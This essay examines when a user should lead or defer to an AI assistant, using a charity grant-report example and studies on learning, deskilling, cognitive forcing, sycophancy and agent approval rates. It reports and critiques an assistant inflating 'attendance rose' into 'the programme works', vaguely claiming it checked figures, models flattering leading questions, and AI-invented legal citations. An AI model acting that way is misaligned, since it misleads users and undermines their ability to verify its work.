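Track records are the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, because a claim that a layperson can't check now may be checkable later. A layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Similarly, the worker can't judge the assistant's theory of what funders dislike, but she can ask it to predict this funder's questions and compare them with the funder's reply. Five or six such predictions would be a small sample, but they would be better evidence of the assistant's knowledge of her field than the quality of its prose.

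### When people lead only on checking

In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old open problem about minimum spanning trees, with AI supplying the main ideas. In a network where each possible link has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight. Since 1995, computer scientists had known a method that makes random choices and takes, on average, time proportional to the number of links. The new algorithm is the first to guarantee that running time without random choices.

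Computer scientist and blogger Scott Aaronson quoted the paper's account of its origins in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

The researchers could leave the ideas to AI partly because everyone working on the problem already agreed on what a solution had to do, so the model had no chance to reframe the problem by redefining success. They also knew enough to check the proof before approving it, and so kept what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over what they published. Someone without their training could have received the same proof and had only formal authority, which is the right to decide whether to post it, with no way to tell whether they should.

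Another paper from the same month, *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), has a different division of work. It deals with spanning trees when some of the costs are uncertain. According to its disclosure, its authors used Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT Astra 6 to check and review the results, and to draft, edit and typeset the text. The disclosure doesn't list ideas among the AI's contributions. Either arrangement can give the work a second look from a person or an AI that didn't produce it.

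Simplifying a proof no longer requires people either. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Lean can confirm that each version is valid, but deciding whether the shorter one helps mathematicians understand the result still takes judgement.

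The charity worker would take a greater risk if she led only on checking, because there is no long-established answer to what her report should prove. She could check every figure against the register and every quotation against the interviews, and still send the funder an accurate report about attendance when the grant was for reducing loneliness.

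## When is it worth leading even if the assistant would do better?

Suppose the charity worker and her trustees have settled what the report is for, and the assistant would now write a better one than she would. She might still want to write it herself because she wants to learn how, has to answer for the result, or wants the work to be her own. None of these reasons depends on her being more accurate. But people can also use them to excuse an old habit, and can often satisfy them without doing the whole job by hand.

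### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A random half had an assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone could search the web during the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

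The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI probably learned from fixing the errors they ran into during the tasks, typically three, compared with one for programmers with AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
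| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

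The last three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones may have learned more with any method. Still, the best and worst methods can look similar from the outside. The two people who scored 86% also let the assistant write their code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. Retyping the assistant's code taught people no more than pasting it.

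*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide in a larger trial. In the second experiment, 585 people practised fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 available, and then everyone tried three more without it. People who had practised with AI solved 71% of those three, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

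Coding agents, which edit a program directly, may leave people understanding even less. In Balepur, Baumler and colleagues' *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 students built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent users made games that worked better, but they knew much less about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot users. Agent users who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of agent users who knew a lot, so a teacher couldn't have told from the finished game who understood it. The agent users still preferred working with the agent because it was quick and easy.

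AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and had most often asked the AI to explain something. Students who used AI mainly to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write without it.

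Incentives may explain part of the difference from Shen and Tamkin's result. The students' pay depended on their performance, whereas the programmers received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. People using AI to meet a deadline at work are probably more like the programmers.

If the charity worker has to write a report like this every year, learning is a good reason for her to go first. She can draft the findings herself, compare her version with the assistant's, ask about the differences and send whichever is better. This takes longer, but the report she sends is no worse. If she already writes such reports well, or will never write another, she has little to gain from learning, and insisting on doing it herself is probably just a habit.

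### Losing a skill one already has

Experienced people might get worse at a task they share with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These are camera examinations of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the doctors' four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but switched it on only on certain days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

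The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Since this kind of AI usually raises detection in trials, a change in patients or workload may account for part of the fall, although a loss of skill could also have lowered that figure.

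A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
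| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But the inexperienced Norwegians had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

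The evidence that experts lose skills is therefore much weaker than the evidence that beginners who hand over a task fail to gain them.

### Which skills a user still needs

Losing a skill matters only if somebody still needs it. Few people can do long division quickly any more, and calculators have made this mostly harmless. Shen and Tamkin likewise expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code. They think people will still need to read code, understand the ideas behind it and find its faults to check what the AI wrote. The AI users in their experiment fell furthest behind in finding faults.

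The charity worker can safely forget how to make a bar chart, because she can see at a glance whether the assistant's chart shows 40 and 52. But if she forgets why a rise without a comparison group doesn't show that the programme caused it, she will no longer notice the problem when the assistant writes "the programme works".

This is a problem for someone who always defers. When the 60% user and the 90% assistant from the earlier example disagreed, the assistant was six times as likely to be right. If the user stops practising and her accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing between two answers, the assistant becomes nine times as likely to be right. She then has more reason to defer and less reason to practise. But the assistant is still wrong on 10% of questions, and she has lost whatever ability she had to recognise those mistakes.

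None of these studies measured whether people became worse at judging AI advice as they used more of it, so the danger of this spiral is plausible but not established. It also matters less where something else can catch the mistakes, as the proof checker Lean does in mathematics.

Practicing a skill enough to keep it may not reduce accuracy much. If the user answered one question in ten herself and always kept her own answer, her and the assistant's combined accuracy would fall from 90% to 87%. It would fall less if she wrote down her answer before looking at the assistant's. She would also learn how often she was right, which she needs to know to decide when to override the assistant.

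### Signing the work

In February 2026 Judge Failla, of the federal court in Manhattan, entered a default judgment against a company in a trademark dispute. The company lost without a trial because its lawyer had repeatedly filed documents citing cases that AI had invented. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. In October Failla also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

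Failla wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI to assist in legal research and writing". She punished the lawyer for refusing to verify what he filed. He could have filed an AI's argument, even one better than he could write, if he had read the cases it relied on.

Signing can also make people answerable for AI use they knew nothing about. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that one lawyer added false citations from ChatGPT without telling the colleagues who signed the briefs with him. Judge Robinson ruled that everyone who signed had a "nondelegable duty" to make reasonable enquiries into the citations before signing.

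These duties apply to lawyers, but a funder who finds a false claim in the charity's report will also ask the worker about it, not the assistant. She doesn't need to have written the claim herself, but she does need to have checked it and be able to explain why the report makes that claim and not another. If a trustee asks why the report hardly mentions loneliness, she can't just say that the assistant suggested it. When she would have to work out a framing herself to be able to defend it, she has a good reason to take the lead on it.

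Being answerable for work can also be a reason to defer to the assistant. If a doctor overrules a more accurate system and misses a tumour, the doctor's signature on the report doesn't help the patient. If the assistant is better at the statistics, the worker's responsibility to the funder is a reason to use its calculation, and to have someone else check it if she can't. Having her name on the cover doesn't oblige her to rewrite every paragraph, since charity trustees routinely sign annual reports that their staff wrote.

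### Wanting the work to be one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote with an AI that acted as either the writer or an editor. They felt less ownership of the text when the AI was the writer, but they were still willing to accept lower pay in return for its help. This suggests that many people will give up some ownership if the help is good enough.

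The feeling of ownership is an unreliable guide to whose ideas are in the text. In another experiment in the paper, people felt more ownership when they worked the AI's suggestions into their text by hand than when the software inserted them. This resembles the case of the programmers who retyped code and learned no more than those who pasted it. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed were also confident that their essays were their own, although the assistant had supplied many of the topics. If the worker wants the report to express what she thinks, changing a few of the assistant's words may make the report feel like hers without making it express her views.

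She also doesn't always have to write every word herself. Some people in the study by Röttger and colleagues said the AI's paragraph expressed their opinion better than their own had. That can be a good reason to use the AI's paragraph, as long as the writer formed the opinion first.

Wanting the work to be one's own is reason enough when nobody else is worse off for it. Someone who enjoys writing doesn't have to be better at it than a machine, just as someone who bakes bread at home doesn't have to compete with the bakery. It is also a strong reason when the reader wants to hear from her in particular. If a long-serving volunteer dies, his family will probably prefer a slightly clumsy letter she wrote herself to a graceful one from an assistant. Some people who sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it.

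The reason is much weaker for the grant report. The funder doesn't mind who phrased the notes under the attendance table, and if the charity loses its grant because she preferred her own confusing summary, the people who use the centre will suffer. She might write the paragraph about why the charity started the programme, which she cares about and knows best, and leave the notes to the assistant.

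## What should a user check before accepting or overriding a framing?

Even if the charity worker leaves most of the writing to the assistant, she has to decide which of its framings to keep. A 12-page report contains hundreds of small choices, and examining every one could take longer than writing the report herself, so she needs to know which ones to check and how to judge them.

### Signs for leading and signs for deferring

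| Sign | Points towards | In the charity report | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal or value has changed | Leading | A report about loneliness has become one about attendance | Argument |
| The framing rests on something the assistant wasn't told | Leading | A similar service nearby closed in the same month | Argument, with some usage data |
| The claim has grown stronger | Leading | "Attendance rose" has become "the programme works" | Experiments on models, but not on users who look out for it |
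| An error would be costly or hard to reverse | Leading | The funder will rely on the claim | Argument |
| The claim is checkable, and someone has checked it | Deferring | The register shows 52 | Experiment |
| The assistant does well in this field | Deferring | Grammar, or a basic bar chart | Experiment |
| The user's only objection is that the wording is unfamiliar | Deferring | She would never have opened with a question | Mostly argument |

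Experiments can't show who ought to choose a charity's aims, so the sign about goals rests on the argument that the charity has to answer for those aims. As for the sign about costs, a high cost is a reason to check more, but it doesn't make the worker's own answer more likely to be right. If the assistant has done a calculation she can't follow, and a mistake could lose the grant, she should ask an evaluator to look at it instead of substituting her own guess.

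Missing information is one of Lange's conditions for reconsidering an AI system's judgement, and it seems common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 occasions when people interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This shows that users often have something to add, though not that they were always right.

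The worker can check whether the assistant has made her claims stronger by comparing its verbs, tenses and qualifications with those in her draft. She should also check whether it has made any claims weaker, especially if she asked it to prepare the report for a sceptical reader.

A claim counts as checkable here only if checking it takes little effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If the assistant gives the page of the register where 52 appears, the worker can confirm the number in a minute. But if it gives three fluent paragraphs on why attendance rose, the quickest way to test them is to investigate the question herself.

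Unfamiliarity is the hardest sign to apply, because a real problem can first appear as a vague sense that something is off. She can try to name a fact the assistant missed, an aim it changed or a step that doesn't follow. The trivia players usually chose well when they drew on something they knew, but feeling sure made them more likely to turn down good advice. If she can't name anything after a few minutes, she should probably keep the assistant's version.

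### Committing to a view first

Several researchers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

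Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion (they could then revise their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause.

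Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing as without it, with people identifying the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt slightly when the AI was right. A rough calculation from the averages puts accuracy in those cases at about 67% with forcing and 72% without. A gap that small could be due to chance, but it is what you would expect if forcing increased under-reliance on the AI.

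At those rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were right on fewer than about 79% of questions. If it were right on 90%, people would score about 63% with forcing and 66% without it. So deciding first makes most sense for questions an assistant is likely to get wrong, such as what the charity's trustees care about, and least sense for those it is likely to get right, such as where to put commas.

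The forcing designs had other drawbacks. People found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and the designs that people liked least tended to be the ones they over-relied on least. The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people who got a wrong suggestion still chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the forcing designs raised this from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

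A later experiment was more discouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who least enjoy demanding thinking.

Committing to a view is also risky because people may then defend it, as the overconfident trivia teams did. It doesn't guarantee independence either, since many of the investors who began by ranking the drug companies still changed their rankings.

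The charity worker can limit the effort by writing down only her framing before she opens the edited report. She might write, "Attendance rose. We don't know why. The funder paid for less loneliness." She could add what would change her mind, such as a comparison group. Nobody has tested that addition, but it gives her a reason to change her framing that doesn't depend on how well the assistant writes.

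### Questioning assumptions and asking for rivals

Many assistants now present a plan before they start a long job, so the user can question the framing before there is a draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, such as a missing step, which carried through to the draft.

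One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a 0 to 1 scale). Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, and doing both exercises was no better than doing one. The prompts didn't noticeably increase mental effort or lead people to reject more good drafts. Yet people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a user's sense that a habit is working may be unreliable.

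Even the result for assumptions is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high for people who had looked for assumptions as for people without a prompt. This reverses the unadjusted result, and the paper doesn't resolve the conflict. Asking "What does this plan assume?" is still worth doing because it takes so little time, but users shouldn't count on it to catch mistakes.

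Users can also make a habit of asking the assistant for rival framings, though the case for this rests on argument rather than direct evidence. A user who sees a second framing can tell that the first was a choice. The what-if result is mildly discouraging, but that question was about changing a step, whereas a rival framing changes the purpose of the work. The charity worker could ask how the report would read to an evaluator who doubts the programme, or to a trustee who wanted it to train volunteers.

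A user should write her own framing before asking the assistant for alternatives, because those alternatives may all leave out the same thing. If the assistant offers three attractive openings, she may also pick the best-written one rather than the one with the best framing.

### Restating the request neutrally

A user can also make the assistant's opinion more informative by not revealing her own. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they made a statement. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* puts the reduction in agreement at 24%, across 440 prompts and models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic.

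Small differences in wording matter. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. Each decision had two defensible options, and the models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about each option in turn, which cancelled out any preference a model had for one of them.

| What the user wrote | How often models agreed, on average |
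|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| The same question, after naming both Luna and Willow | 31% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Many newer models agree less when a user ends with "right?" but more when the user states the preference in another way. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" and rose by 48 after "I've settled on it". Parikh concludes that these models are reacting to the form of the sentence rather than consistently discounting leading questions.

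In Parikh's study, sounding tentative didn't help either. Unsure users had the least influence in the study by Seo and colleagues, but that study used factual questions, where a model could keep giving a correct answer. In Parikh's study, "maybe" may also have changed the question, because a model can agree that either name might be better.

The most useful lesson for the charity worker is to name both options. She could ask, "Does this evidence show that the programme caused the rise, or only that attendance rose?" However, this may make a model less likely to choose one. When Parikh named both options, models more often answered no to each. That is unhelpful for a cat's name, but "I can't tell from this" may be the right answer when the question is about a causal claim.

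### What the assistant can do

The software can also take on some of the work, and one design question is when it should offer help. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles and two ways of getting help. They could press a button or set a timer beforehand so that help came after they had been idle for, say, ten seconds. Performance was similar, but people viewed the AI more positively with the timer.

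That experiment gave only correct help, so it can't show which arrangement makes people better at judging advice. But the timer could remedy reactive writing. Someone who delays suggestions by a minute, instead of getting one at every pause, has time to finish her own thought.

An assistant could also tell users about its leanings. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal pieces with an AI. Some first saw a chart of the AI's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. It also made the writing more distinctive, but only when the chart didn't compare the AI's values with the writer's own.

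Using less AI text doesn't necessarily mean using it well. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values in the chart, so people may have rejected good sentences. They also didn't measure whether the writers' opinions shifted. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings about bias did not change such shifts.

Third, the assistant could keep a list of what it and the user have agreed. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes marking each assumption behind a decision as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The software would hold back a high-stakes action while any assumption it depends on was unsettled, unless the user overrode the hold and the software recorded the risk. The user would set the goals and decide how much evidence is enough.

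In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants a student to understand Newton's third law and sets a target of 80% on practice questions. The student scores 85% but can't explain the law or apply it to swimming. The faulty assumption was that a high score meant understanding. If the assistant had listed that assumption as a draft, the teacher could have tested it by asking the student to explain the law before moving him on.

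The charity makes the same kind of assumption, that people who attend more are less lonely. If an assistant listed it as a draft, it would be much harder to overlook. Jain hasn't tested the design with users, and keeping the list would take time. *AI Watchdog* offers some support for part of it, though, citing a study in which people became better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when it broke the work into goals and assumptions they could edit. The worker could get much of the benefit from a half-page list she keeps herself.

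### Approving every step or stepping in

When an assistant works alone for an hour, the user can approve each action or let the assistant run and step in when something looks wrong. Data from Claude Code suggest that people who approve every action soon stop looking at what they approve, so this may be less safe than it sounds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, such as running a command. That may be reasonable, since most such actions are harmless. But in a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

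The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But low stakes can't easily explain why people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, because the stakes stayed the same.

People pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of actions. A plan also contains most of the framing, since it defines the job and what will count as finished.

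Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt to stop an action, whereas beginners can refuse it when asked. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The figures describe what experienced users do, not whether it gives better results.

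Waiting for the assistant to ask isn't enough either. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops are to clarify a vague request. But it can't ask about a problem it has no reason to suspect, which is why so many user interruptions supply missing context.

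Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the success rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

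A Claude model based these ratings on the transcripts, including how precisely people gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions were going well. Still, most of the difference was between novices and people with a working knowledge of the subject, which is encouraging for someone who knows her charity well but has never trained as an evaluator.

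All this evidence comes from programming, where tests catch many mistakes. For a report, agreeing the outline and main claims before the assistant starts is the equivalent of reviewing the plan. The worker can then let the assistant draft, and closely read the passages that make those claims. This is likely to work better than approving a long series of tracked changes.

### Deciding on the charity report

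The assistant has now returned the report. It has made the prose clearer, changed "attendance rose" to "the programme works", and said in a note that it has checked the figures. The worker has her own three sentences beside her.

She should accept the prose. Current assistants are good at this kind of editing, a clumsy phrase would do little harm, and she can undo the edits. She reads it once, checking only for changes to numbers, verbs and qualifications. She dislikes two of the new sentences but can't say what is wrong with them, so she leaves them in.

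She should reject the causal claim. It is stronger than her original wording, there was no comparison group, and she knows about the closed service, which she never mentioned to the assistant. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the programme caused the rise. She and the trustees require 80%, so she restores "attendance rose".

Before accepting or rejecting the note about the figures, she asks the assistant, "Which document did you compare 40 and 52 with, and on which pages do they appear?" Asking "Did you check properly?" would invite reassurance. If the assistant names two pages of the register, she checks them. If it says it only made sure the numbers were the same throughout the report, she compares them with the register herself.

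That leaves what the funder needs to know. The assistant can predict what funders usually ask, and it may be right that they like a confident opening. But the grant was for reducing loneliness, and the worker and her trustees have to answer for how they describe the result. She decides that the funder should hear about the closed service and the interviews, even though both make the report less impressive. The opening now reads:

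"Attendance rose from 40 to 52 after the programme began. A similar service nearby closed in the same month, so we cannot say how much of the rise was due to the programme. Two of the six people we interviewed told us they felt less lonely."

She asks the assistant to check those sentences for clarity and to leave the claims alone.

### If there had been a comparison group

Suppose instead that 120 people had applied for the programme's 60 places, and the charity had drawn lots. The number coming to the centre regularly, not counting the programme's own sessions, rose from 40 to 52 among the 60 who got a place and from 40 to 41 among the 60 who didn't.

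The service closure and the season affected both groups, so neither explains the difference between them. The comparison group rose by one, which is roughly what would have happened without the programme, so the programme probably accounts for about 11 of the 12 extra people. With groups this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 20.

If the programme had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3 lotteries out of 100. Suppose it would appear in 60 out of 100 if the programme did help. The result is then 20 times as likely if the programme helped, which raises the worker's estimate from 50% to about 95%. Even a sceptical trustee who started at 20% would reach 83%, still above the threshold they had agreed.

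So when the assistant changes "attendance rose" to "the programme raised attendance", she should accept it, whatever the charity's aim was. She can also accept "the programme works" if the aim was to raise attendance, but not if it was to reduce loneliness, because she doesn't yet know whether it did.

She may feel uneasy about the assistant's wording, but only because it is unfamiliar. The charity never claimed in its earlier reports to have caused anything. If she changes the sentence back to "attendance rose", she will be under-relying on the assistant, and the funder may never learn that the programme made a difference.
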